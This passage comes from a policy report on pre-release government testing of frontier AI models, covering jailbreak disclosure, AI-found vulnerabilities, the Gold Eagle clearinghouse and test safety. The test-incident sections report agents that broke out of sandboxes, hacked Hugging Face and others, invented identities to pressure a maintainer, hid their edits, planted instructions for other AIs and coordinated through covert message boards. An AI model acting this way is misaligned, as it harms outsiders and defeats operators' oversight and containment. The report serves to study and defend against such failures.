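Alder could itself pass on the warning through the Frontier Model Forum, if both companies are members. But it has no obligation to help a competitor, and might prefer not to reveal that its new model has a problem. CERT/CC could coordinate the warnings instead, which would be especially useful if the jailbreak works on five or six models.

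Twenty days is enough for some repairs. Both companies could reproduce the jailbreak in a day or two and block the exact prompt soon afterwards. OpenAI fixed the problem CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent in one business day, although that attack depended partly on ordinary software flaws. Retraining a filter on variations of the jailbreak might take another week, leaving about ten days for the tester to attack the new version and for Alder to correct it again. Twenty days would probably not be enough for another round of post-training and full tests of the result.

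Alder's real deadline for fixing the flaw is later than day 30. The banks are vetted and want the model for security work, so they may be allowed to use it for some of the tasks the jailbreak unlocks. The flaw becomes much more dangerous when the public gets the model two months later. Alder could therefore give the banks the model on time, with a warning and close monitoring, and retrain it over the next two months. This works only if the tester can keep checking repairs after the 30 days, and the order doesn't provide for that.

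Few current rules cover flaws found only in testing. The August framework may contain a procedure for them, but it hasn't been published. European and Californian law require companies to report certain serious incidents, but a jailbreak that has worked only in a test would probably not count as one. The Frontier Model Forum argues that companies should share information about near misses voluntarily, and that they will share less if doing so triggers a legal duty to report.

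The government's one forceful option would be to restrict Birch's model through export controls, as it did with Fable 5 when Anthropic didn't immediately fix the reported jailbreak. But officials would have to choose between making a private request and forcing a widely used product off the market, with no published procedure for anything in between.

CNAS proposes that CAISI and the NSA create such a procedure. They would reproduce each reported jailbreak, try it on other companies' models, rate it, share the findings across government and authorise safe disclosure. Responses could range from fixing the flaw to checking users' identities or, in the worst case, withdrawing the model. This would answer most of the questions that Alder and Birch face. CAISI would be a better recipient for the reports than the NSA, which could have its own uses for a jailbreak that works on a foreign company's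 model. The same concern applies to the reporting system that a defence undersecretary is building for the Super Intelligence Force.

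## What happens to software vulnerabilities that an unreleased model finds?

Defenders can use a model that is good at breaking into computers to find flaws that need repair. If they get the model a few weeks before its release, they can fix flaws before attackers use it to look for them. But the flaws are in browsers, databases and routers, which the AI company usually can't fix itself. It has to report them to the people who maintain the software, who then have to find time to fix them.

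### What defenders found with Mythos Preview

Project Glasswing is the best-documented attempt to give defenders this head start. In April Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations, which scanned their own software while Anthropic scanned open-source programs. Anthropic reported that by 22 May they had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. On 2 June, the day Trump signed EO 14409, Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

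Few of the vulnerabilities that the model found in open-source software were known to have been patched by late May. The model had flagged 23,019 possible vulnerabilities, including 6,202 that Anthropic rated high or critical. Six outside security firms checked 1,752 of those and confirmed that 1,587 (about 91%) were real and that 1,094 were high or critical. By then Anthropic had told maintainers about 1,596 vulnerabilities in 281 projects and knew of 97 patches, according to the company dashboard quoted in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026).

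Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, called the low number of patches "weird" and objected that Anthropic was asking for trust instead of releasing details. Some secrecy is unavoidable, because describing an unpatched flaw helps attackers. When Schneier wrote in June, Anthropic was already publishing totals on its dashboard and in a ledger of findings it had launched in May.

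The ledger has not satisfied critics. In November the security company VulnCheck counted 37,966 findings in it but only 217 fixes. Since early September, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Three weeks later, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reported more fixes from Anthropic's disclosure programme.

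| Date in 2026 | What the total covers | Total | Known fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | Vulnerabilities reported to open-source maintainers | 1,596 | 97 |
| 2 November | All findings in the ledger, including unconfirmed ones | 37,966 | 217 |
| 30 November | Vulnerabilities in the disclosure programme, across 680 projects | 5,087 | 629 |

The 0.6% repair rate obtained by dividing 217 by 37,966 is misleading because it counts flaws that nobody has confirmed or reported to maintainers, who therefore can't fix them. The disclosure programme's totals for May and November give a fairer comparison. Between those months, the share of flaws with a known fix doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number without one tripled from about 1,500 to about 4,450.

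It is unclear why the count of fixes rose from 217 to 629 within a month, though the ledger may have been out of date. VulnCheck, which had found 442 CVE entries that credit Anthropic, notes that Anthropic updates the ledger in infrequent batches. The ledger also leaves out a large part of the project. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, points out that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco can find and patch flaws in their own software without this appearing in Anthropic's figures. Outsiders can't count those repairs, which may be the project's main benefit.

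VulnCheck also reports that attackers have exploited only two of the 442 vulnerabilities, and doubts that the rest are of much use to them. The low number is weak evidence either way, because flaws also go unexploited when defenders patch them before attackers learn of them, as early access is meant to allow.

There is better evidence that some reports waste maintainers' time. Since October, Anthropic has offered open-source projects a scanning service that leaves more of the checking to them. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had assessed 25 of the 34 reports published by November. They rejected 19 and rated the other six as low severity. By contrast, the ledger gives a true-positive rate of 94.2%. Curl is a single project and may not be typical.

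### Gold Eagle

On 14 July 2026, the administration announced Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse that EO 14409 required. Its members are the secretaries of the Treasury, Defense and Homeland Security, the National Cyber Director, and the directors of the NSA and CISA, according to Steptoe's *Gold Eagle AI Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight*. Open-source groups and infrastructure companies also take part. The administration did not name them at the launch, but Anthropic has said it will participate, Cybersecurity Dive reported.

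Officials' statements and CISA's guidance suggest that a finding takes this route:

1. A company, agency or researcher reports a flaw that an AI model has found.
2. Gold Eagle's software helps to check whether the flaw is real and whether somebody has already reported it.
3. If the report meets the requirements for coordinated disclosure, it opens a case in VINCE, a platform run by Carnegie Mellon University through which finders and software makers work on a flaw in private.
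4. Engineers from government and industry decide which flaws are most urgent and work on fixes.
5. The clearinghouse sends information about the flaw and its repair to the organisations that need it.

*CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (Jamison, 2026) describes the screening and the VINCE cases. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* covers the White House briefing that described the joint team of engineers. CyberScoop's *White House details 'Gold Eagle' clearinghouse for AI cyber threats* reports that officials also plan to search for flaws themselves with closed models, including Mythos. It calls VINCE a new platform, but CISA was already using it for ordinary disclosure.

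Gold Eagle can't order a company to fix anything. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) reported that the administration had not specified in its announcement which agency would oversee daily operations, how it would protect sensitive data, or how the clearinghouse would fit with CISA's existing programmes.

CISA has since answered part of the last question. Its August guidance describes Gold Eagle as an addition to existing disclosure programmes and tells people with "traditional" reports to keep using VINCE. It is less clear where researchers should report a flaw they found partly by hand and partly with AI.

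It is still unclear who manages the clearinghouse day to day. CyberScoop reports that the Treasury does, while *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, a law firm's guide from September 2026, says that the Treasury, CISA and the Defense Department manage it together. The guide also advises companies to check, before they share anything, what legal protection they would have.

Data protection matters most while a flaw has no patch. At the launch, officials were still building a system to distribute vulnerabilities without leaking them. Two weeks later, there was no guidance on confidentiality, how companies could join or how officials would set priorities, according to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026).

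Companies also worry that a report could be used against them in court or by a regulator. Shane Barney, a former federal security chief, said in GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* that companies might hesitate to report a flaw that has no fix yet. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives them some protection from lawsuits and regulators when they share threat information. A White House official said that without the law, Gold Eagle would be "fundamentally challenged". The law was due to expire at the end of September. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* that Congress temporarily extended it to 11 December, and that banks and utilities want it extended to 2035.

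The White House said at the launch that Gold Eagle had already begun to receive and rank vulnerabilities, but it gave no figures. The government does not appear to have published any by early December, so outsiders can't tell how many reports the clearinghouse has received or whether it has led to any patches that would not have been made anyway.

### Is repair the real bottleneck?

A month after the launch, several of the security specialists Cybersecurity Dive interviewed doubted that Gold Eagle would help much. Defenders now have ways to find flaws, but volunteers who maintain open-source programs can't keep up with the reports, and some companies fix the wrong flaws first. Even when a patch exists, a power company may not know that it uses the faulty code, or may be unable to update a custom-built control system. In March the security firm Mandiant said that patches came an average of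 seven days after exploits.

A better-coordinated search does not shorten these delays. It may not even prevent duplicated effort, because researchers around the world will keep scanning whatever they like. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, said that "deconfliction only works on the people inside the tent". Dan Lorenc, head of the software security firm Chainguard, thought the concern about validation was "probably a bit outdated", since organisations had got much better at separating real flaws from AI-generated nonsense. The rejected curl reports suggest he was too optimistic, at least for some projects.

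Both nevertheless saw a use for the clearinghouse. Moussouris said that checking reports, removing duplicates and sending fixes to everyone affected would have "real value" if officials did it well. Lorenc wanted the government to tell people about a flaw and what they could do about it.

Sorting reports can help even when nobody repairs code any faster. Suppose a small open-source project receives 100 reports at once and its volunteers can handle 20 a week. Ten reports describe serious flaws, 50 describe minor ones, and 40 are duplicates or mistakes. If the volunteers take them in random order, they will reach about two of the serious flaws in the first week and need five weeks to reach them all. If somebody first removes the duplicates and mistakes and puts the serious flaws at the top, the volunteers can handle all ten in the first week.

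The duplicates in this example are realistic. VulnCheck found that the number of duplicates in Anthropic's ledger rose from 2 to 1,670 between 8 September and 2 November. It attributes the rise to other people finding the same flaws while Anthropic's reports waited. Some of those people may be attackers, which is another reason to rank the waiting reports.

The government can also help rank the flaws, because it knows which industries foreign hackers are targeting and volunteer maintainers usually don't. CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, called in August for "ruthless prioritization", and the agency has directed civilian federal agencies to first repair the flaws that pose a demonstrable risk. A short list of urgent patches might most benefit small utilities and local governments, which can't afford to search for flaws themselves.

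But the sorting takes time too. If it took four weeks, the project in the example would have done better to start on the unsorted pile. Moussouris warned that the CERT Coordination Center, which runs VINCE, doesn't have enough analysts for a programme of this size, so reports could wait for weeks or months. She also called a central store of unpatched flaws a "juicy target" for hackers, who would otherwise have to break into more than a thousand separate projects and companies.

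Others objected to the Treasury's role or to the whole idea. The government put the Treasury in charge partly because large banks were among the first users of Mythos. But researchers and software makers have worked with CERT/CC and CISA for years and have no such relationship with the Treasury. Alex Stamos, chief security officer at the AI coding security firm Corridor, would rather restore CISA's lost staff and partnerships. Industry also has its own schemes. The Linux Foundation runs Akrites with support from Anthropic and Microsoft, Chainguard runs Athena with partners including Cisco and JPMorgan Chase, and IBM and Red Hat have launched Lightwell.

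Another scanning programme would probably add little, as the sceptics argue. The case for ranking flaws, removing duplicates and circulating patches is stronger, but this work depends on having enough analysts, and the order provided no new money. Paying for CERT/CC staff and for engineers to help volunteer maintainers would do more for security than finding another 10,000 flaws.

Deadlines are a cheaper way to speed up repairs. EconoTimes reports that from January 2027 Anthropic plans to give maintainers 30 days to work on high- and critical-severity flaws before technical details become public, instead of the usual 90. The shorter deadline may hurry a large company that has been slow to act. But a volunteer with 50 open reports can't work three times as fast, and publishing the details of an unpatched flaw would help attackers.

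### When an agency would rather keep the flaw

An intelligence agency that finds a flaw may not want it fixed. An unpatched flaw in a common router could let the NSA into a foreign ministry's network, but it also leaves American hospitals that use the router open to anyone else who discovers the flaw. US agencies weigh these interests through the *Vulnerabilities Equities Process* (VEP), in which they decide whether to tell the software's maker about a flaw or keep it secret for use in espionage, military operations or law enforcement.

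The White House published the charter for this process in November 2017, six months after the WannaCry ransomware spread around the world using an exploit leaked from the NSA. Under the charter, an agency submits any newly discovered flaw that is not publicly known and recommends either disclosing it or keeping it secret. Other agencies with an interest have five business days to agree or object. If they can't settle a disagreement, a board from about ten departments and agencies votes, and the losing side can appeal to the National Security Council. The board considers how widely people use the product, how much damage an attacker could do, how likely others are to find the flaw, and how valuable it is for intelligence. Every year, the board reconsiders each flaw it has kept secret. The NSA provides the secretariat.

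Suppose the NSA receives an unreleased model under EO 14409, uses it to test a popular e-mail server and finds a new vulnerability. The charter's basic test depends on the vulnerability, not on how an agency found it, so the NSA should have to submit this one like any other.

However, the charter has an exception for flaws that the government cannot handle in the normal way because of sensitive operations or agreements with private or foreign partners. The details are in a classified annex. Under EO 14409, developers give the government access to their models on conditions that cover confidentiality, use and disclosure. If those conditions restricted what the NSA could reveal about its results, the agency might argue that the exception applied. The argument would be weak for a flaw in somebody else's e-mail server, because the agency could report it without revealing anything about the model.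 But outsiders cannot read the annex or the agreements.

Another difficulty is the number of flaws. According to an unclassified government report, agencies disclosed 39 vulnerabilities through the process in the 2023 fiscal year, ten of which they had first considered in earlier years. The report did not include the number they kept secret. Mythos Preview found thousands of serious flaws within weeks. If the NSA found even 500 with a newer model, officials could hardly discuss each one separately.

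A secret flaw is most valuable when nobody else is likely to find it. If the NSA found it with a model that banks will receive next month and the public soon after, many other people will shortly be able to find it the same way. The flaw will then be less useful for espionage and more dangerous to leave unpatched. It would make sense for agencies to disclose flaws found with an unreleased model before its planned release, unless they can show a strong reason not to.

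The public record does not show whether the government follows such a rule. Defense One reported that the NSA has used versions of Mythos to look for weaknesses in foreign networks. Some of those networks presumably run software that Americans also use. The public record also does not show whether the agency has used a model before its release to search for new flaws, whether it submitted any to the equities process, or whether the developer learned of them. Whether the developer learns of such flaws may depend on where the model runs, since a developer can record what happens on its own servers but not on a classified government network.

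Gold Eagle adds another uncertainty because its members include the NSA's director. The equities charter excludes flaws that outside researchers report and intend to disclose promptly, so officials should pass these reports to the software's maker without debating whether to keep the flaws secret. That exclusion does not by itself stop the NSA from using a reported flaw before the maker patches it. A published rule against such use would probably make companies more willing to report flaws.

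### Choosing the trusted partners

Anthropic chose the members of Project Glasswing itself. In October it merged the project with a separate verification programme and created three tiers of access, according to Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*. EO 14409 gives the government a role in choosing who gets access to covered models, but does not specify how officials and developers should choose between, for example, a large bank and the volunteers who maintain a program that every bank uses.

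The Federation of American Scientists proposed in October that NIST publish its criteria for early access. Early access is valuable commercially as well as for defence. A security company can use a two-month head start with a model to improve its products and win customers from its rivals. If the criteria are secret, a rejected company can't tell whether it failed a security check or lacked political connections, and a small water utility may not know that it could apply.

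Officials have a reasonable argument for keeping the partners' names secret, since thieves could use a list to work out where to look for a powerful unreleased model. That argument doesn't apply to the criteria, because attackers learn little from a rule that partners must protect their accounts and report the flaws they find.

If repair is the bottleneck, the criteria should also favour organisations that can repair software. A bank that finds a flaw in its own payment system can fix it, but if the flaw is in a commercial database, the bank can only report it and wait. Giving the database's maker access first would remove the reporting step. Access may not be enough for open-source programs, because a model that produces more reports will not help a volunteer who already has too many. These projects need engineers who can write and test patches, and a large company could be required to supply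 some in return for early access.

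## What can go wrong during the tests?

A test of hacking ability can turn into a real break-in. Between July and September 2026, AISI, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that AI agents meant to be working on practice targets had attacked real people or companies without being told to. Giving an unreleased model to a government also brings more familiar risks, such as theft, disloyal staff and the temptation to use the model for espionage.

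### AISI's test of two practice networks

AISI wanted to compare a new cyber range with an existing one. It ran seven models on the two ranges, 122 times in total, and asked them to solve a hacking challenge. The agents had access to the open internet, and AISI had switched off the developers' filters against hacking. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 actions, across ten runs, in which agents went beyond the task and targeted real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

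In the most serious incident, a Mythos 5 agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It researched the project's maintainers and invented several identities to pressure one of them into accepting the code. When someone publicly questioned the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also sent malicious files to real people and planted instructions where it expected other AI systems to read them. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others working on the same challenge, and later agents found the messages and used that agent's accounts.

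AISI found that no real-world harm resulted, largely because people were careful. A maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it only in an isolated environment. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, an anonymity network. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert, but the unsanctioned activity had begun on 25 July. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the agents as they worked.

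Mythos 5 went beyond the task in 9 of its 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3%). These rates are a poor guide to how either model would behave elsewhere. Some agents built on what earlier ones had left behind, so the runs were not independent. In some runs, a mistake in AISI's instructions also made the task look impossible within its limits. But the mistake can't fully explain the misbehaviour, because it also occurred in runs where agents had the information they needed.

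The model may have believed the people were part of the exercise, but this is a weak defence. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by recreating the situation in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results. The researchers recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of a failure even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

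### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

The OpenAI incident did more damage. The company was using the ExploitGym benchmark to measure its models' hacking ability and decide what safeguards they would need. It ran the models with reduced safeguards on isolated virtual computers, called *sandboxes*. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity in the incident to an internal research model, comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, that the company did not intend to release.

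The trouble began during that model's training, when an agent left a note for other agents in an internal store of software packages on 12 May. The agents gradually turned the store into a message board. By 26 May an agent had reached the internet without permission. An internal team noticed signs of both problems that month, but the managers who later handled the first security incident did not know how significant they were. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, and the staff on call decided they did not need to stop the evaluation, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). After an outage on 4 July, OpenAI rebuilt the software store, which happened to erase the message board, and resumed testing. The agents had a new board by 8 July.

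Agents that were stuck on their tasks looked for answers on outside services. They broke into a customer's application on Modal, a cloud platform, and then into Hugging Face. There they ran code on dozens of servers, stole credentials and obtained some private data. GPT-5.6 Sol agents copied private evaluation data into a public dataset. The agents that broke in could also have changed Hugging Face's private source code, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, but the company found no sign that they had altered public models or datasets. Other agents gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data or its products.

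Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July and attributed it to an AI agent, but did not know whose model was behind it. OpenAI received an alert about its own systems on 19 July and realised the next day that its own test had caused the intrusion, four days after Hugging Face had made it public.

Much of the attack did not even help the agents cheat. Most of them already had the answer they needed for their task, but they had read online that the benchmark also checked how a model found the answer, so they kept breaking into systems to look for the proper solution. OpenAI's version of the benchmark had no such check.

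Fortune (2026) reports that experts did not consider this the worst kind of AI misbehaviour, partly because OpenAI had deliberately removed or reduced the models' safeguards. Customers get a version with safeguards, so they have a fair reason not to panic. This is less reassuring about testing, because measuring hacking ability usually requires a model without safeguards. The missing safeguards explain why the models were able to attack, but not why they chose targets that nobody had given them. In its written reasoning, one agent described the attack on Hugging Face as "arguably unauthorized".

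The incident also shows a limit of testing before release. EO 14409 ties the government's 30 days to a planned release, so a research model that its developer doesn't plan to release might never enter the programme, even though it can do serious damage during training and testing.

### Breaches at a shared testing company

Anthropic disclosed three incidents on 30 July and a fourth in September. In each, a Claude model taking a hacking test gained unauthorised access to somebody else's real systems. The test instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds that one evaluation partner had built all four tests, and that Anthropic has notified everyone affected.

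Anthropic found the first three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what a model did during a test. In August, while preparing material for METR, staff discovered that the search had missed some transcripts of tests with internet access. These contained the fourth incident, which happened in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had not noticed it for at least six months, even though it had a complete record of the breach. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

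Sibenco identifies the partner as Irregular and reports that a Meta incident and a second OpenAI incident arose in Irregular's test environment. Developers that share a specialist tester don't each have to build a test environment, but one faulty environment can then cause break-ins by several companies' models. A government that hired private assessors would face the same risk.

### Why safer tests are less realistic

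Testers could have prevented most of these incidents by cutting off the internet, leaving the filters on and setting easier tasks. But they would then have learned much less about what an attacker could do with the model.

| Test condition | Why testers want it | How it adds danger |
|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Real attackers download tools and look things up | Agents can reach people and companies outside the test |
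| No filters against hacking | Filters would hide the model's full ability | Nothing in the product blocks an attack on the wrong target |
| Very hard tasks | Easy tasks don't show where a model's ability ends | Agents that can't find a permitted solution may try forbidden ones |
| A large computing budget | A small budget can make a capable model look weak | Agents have more time to find a way out |
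| A lifelike target | A model may behave differently if it recognises a test | It is harder to tell real systems from simulated ones |

OpenAI's figures support the concern about hard tasks. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by an OpenAI model before the incident. These made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. Most of the activity also came from agents that used unusually large amounts of computing for reasoning, which is a problem for testers who need to give agents a large computing budget.

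Some of these dangers are easier to reduce than others. AISI had allowed internet access so that agents could download tools, but testers can instead keep copies of common tools inside the test environment. This would make the test slightly less realistic, though most attackers probably use a fairly predictable set of tools. It would not remove the danger completely, because agents used OpenAI's software store, which supplied packages to isolated agents, to reach the internet. A tool store therefore needs as much protection as any other connection to the outside.

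Testers can also check that each task has a permitted solution and let the agent report that it is stuck. These steps would have removed the mistake in AISI's instructions, but they can't fully solve OpenAI's problem, because a useful benchmark includes some tasks that no model has solved yet.

Clearer instructions are worth having, since AISI had not specifically told its agents to leave real people alone. But instructions are not enough, because Mythos 5 attacked in simulations even when it could state that real people would suffer. In Anthropic's four incidents, the instructions may have made things worse, because a model told that everything around it is simulated has a reason to treat a real company as part of the exercise.

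Fully simulating the test environment protects outsiders best, and AISI did this for its September test of GPT-6 Astra. The drawback is that a model may detect that it is being tested (evaluation awareness), which makes it harder to learn whether it would stay within its limits outside the simulation.

### AISI's pause and its new safeguards

AISI stopped its highest-risk cyber evaluations and committed to three changes before resuming them. Staff must now justify internet access for each test instead of granting it by default, and they are building finer controls on what an agent can reach. New monitoring tools track each test as it runs and can block actions outside the test's scope. AISI also redesigned its evaluations to assume that a capable model may try to exceed its task, and added checks that the intended solution works.

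The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, helped with this work. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, had warned in August that relying on detection after an incident "will not be enough" (Muncaster, 2026, *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*). On 1 October AISI announced that it had made the three changes and could resume most of its evaluation work.

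The pause made AISI's most demanding hacking tests unavailable for two unusually busy months, although some other testing continued. During that time, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI can't compel companies to share models, so it also has to keep their confidence that it can test safely.

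AISI had some warning that agents might misbehave. In April it reported that an agent in one of its sandboxes had worked out the organisation's name and a human operator's identity. On 21 July, four days before the incident began, AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. AISI acknowledges that it had accepted the risk of open internet access with older models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved.

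AISI described the changes as a first phase, and they cover "most" evaluation activity, not all of it. In August it was auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour and discussing the scope of an independent review with METR. Live monitoring may become less reliable, because several properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, as AISI reported in December.

Speed also makes monitoring difficult. Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events from an attack that took place over a weekend, or about six a minute if they were spread evenly over 48 hours. A person can't review every action at that rate, so testers need automatic systems that can cut an agent off. Those systems will sometimes stop legitimate work, but that is acceptable in a test without safeguards.

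### Voluntary rules for test environments

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, published on 16 October 2026 by CISA, the NSA and NIST's centre for testing AI, recommends ten practices for companies and other organisations that train or test advanced agents. It advises testers to limit an agent's connections to an approved list where possible, route necessary traffic through a monitored gateway, and build ways to shut the agent down quickly. It also advises them to expect that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in the test environment.

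The guidance defines a *control incident* as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that break its operator's limits, whether or not they affect outsiders. A near-miss is an event that could foreseeably have led to such an incident. By this definition, OpenAI probably had a control incident in May, when its agents set up an unauthorised channel and reached the internet. The guidance also includes a practice on notifying the government. If that practice had existed at the time and OpenAI had followed it, officials might have learned of the problem weeks before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

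Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, calls this the most detailed federal guidance so far on securing test environments, but it is voluntary. It also leaves severity scoring for incidents to future work, so two organisations could disagree about whether an event is serious enough to report.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Securing AI testing environments* (2026), published in November, warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. It advises testers to rehearse emergency shutdowns and use passwords and keys that expire quickly. AISI (2026) had similarly written in October that test environments must prevent harm regardless of whether the models "behave as expected".

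### The risks of giving a government the model

EO 14409 places conditions on the government's access, including conditions on confidentiality, insider risk and use. Outsiders can't see what these conditions require in practice, but the conditions are much better suited to some risks than to others.

The August framework's reported security measures address the risk of theft most directly. They should make it hard to remove a model's weights, which are very large files. The government's test results are harder to protect because they are small. A universal jailbreak may fit on a single page, and a list of the attacks a model performs well would help a foreign intelligence service decide whether to steal the model.

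The same difference in size matters for insiders, because a dishonest official would struggle to walk out with the weights but could memorise a jailbreak. The logs that the framework reportedly requires may help investigators identify the person later, which is a deterrent, but they can't make the jailbreak secret again. Limiting the number of people with access is more useful. If each person independently has a one in a thousand chance of leaking something, the chance of at least one leak is about 5% with 50 people and 18% with 200. The framework reportedly involves officials from several parts of the administration, which adds expertise but makes it harder to keep the group small. Security clearances don't remove the risk, since the exploit used in the WannaCry attack leaked from the NSA.

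After the summer's incidents, officials also have to consider that the model itself might leak information. The agent that identified AISI from inside a sandbox was not purpose-built for hacking. If the NSA tests a model on a copy of a sensitive network, the agent may learn about the network, the secret tasks and the people running the test. Keeping the test off the internet would greatly reduce the danger. But if an agent escaped and attacked a foreign company, the victim would trace the attack to an American intelligence agency, and the company's government might not believe it was an accident.

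Trump signed the order seven weeks before OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack. Officials completed the framework two weeks after the disclosure, so they had some time to add rules for containing a model during a test, but the public does not know whether they did. The NSA helped write the October guidance and presumably takes it seriously, but outsiders can't check whether the classified tests follow it.

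The order's terms are weakest against offensive use by the agency that tests the model. Rules on insider risk are aimed at employees who act without authorisation, but an NSA team ordered to attack a foreign network with the model would be authorised. Confidentiality would make such use harder for outsiders to discover. The Vulnerabilities Equities Process would not prevent it either, because that process covers newly discovered flaws, and an agency could use the model to exploit publicly known flaws that the target has not patched.

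The remaining condition, on "use", could limit officials to testing an unreleased model and require a separate agreement for anything else. This would not stop the NSA from using released models for espionage, but it would stop the government from using a safety test to obtain a weapon early. Somebody independent of the testing team would have to check that officials obeyed the limit and deleted any copies afterwards. The government could publish such a rule without revealing anything about the tests.

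## Is the testing voluntary in practice, and should it be?

Companies can legally refuse government testing before a release, and most leading US developers have agreed to it. In June 2026, however, the government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models it had already launched, and OpenAI limited the launch of one of its own models at the government's request. Both companies were already cooperating with officials. They objected to losing control over when and to whom they could release a finished model.

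### How Fable 5 came off the market

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and gave Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the US government, AISI, private testers and the company's own staff had together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards. In *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, Freifeld and Shepardson cite a person close to the company who said the government had approved the release.

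Researchers at Amazon then found a way round the safeguards. According to Anthropic, they did little more than ask Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The model identified several vulnerabilities, work that its safeguards were supposed to block.

People close to Anthropic dispute the official account of what happened next. *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) describes tense calls on 12 June between officials and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. According to We Got This Covered, a news site summarising Politico's reporting, Treasury Secretary Bessent told Amodei he was making a "bad decision" by not withdrawing the model. A senior White House official said that the NSA had verified Amazon's findings and that export controls were a "last resort". According to Fortune (2026), David Sacks wrote that Amodei had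 refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 that afternoon. It required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (News Times, 2026). US export law also treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the requirement covered some of Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

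Lutnick granted exemptions from the export controls on 26 June. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the exemptions, and Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* quotes the conditions. Lutnick withdrew the controls entirely on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* describes what the company reportedly agreed to in return.

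| Date | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Licence needed for any foreign person anywhere | The same | Threat of criminal and civil penalties |
| 26 June | No change | No licence needed for certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's | Anthropic works with the government on standards and releases; Lutnick may change the terms |
| 30 June | No licence needed | No licence needed | Anthropic looks for and fixes security risks, collaborates on future releases and reports malicious activity |

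Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, therefore came back first. This order makes some sense because only a few vetted organisations could use Mythos 5, while anyone could sign up for Fable 5.

### What was the danger?

Officials gave at least three reasons for the restrictions. Lutnick's letter cited a risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would obtain the models. Officials also cited the jailbreak, which they told Anthropic about only verbally. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that another official told Axios the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, which might take a few weeks.

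These reasons are compatible, since a foreign spy could use a jailbreak to attack a badly defended American agency, but they call for different remedies. A better filter deals with a jailbreak, identity checks make access harder for foreign spies, and only time helps an agency that has not yet patched its systems. The government withdrew the controls soon after Anthropic built a new filter, which suggests that the jailbreak mattered most. But Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* notes that it was not immediately clear which changes had satisfied officials.

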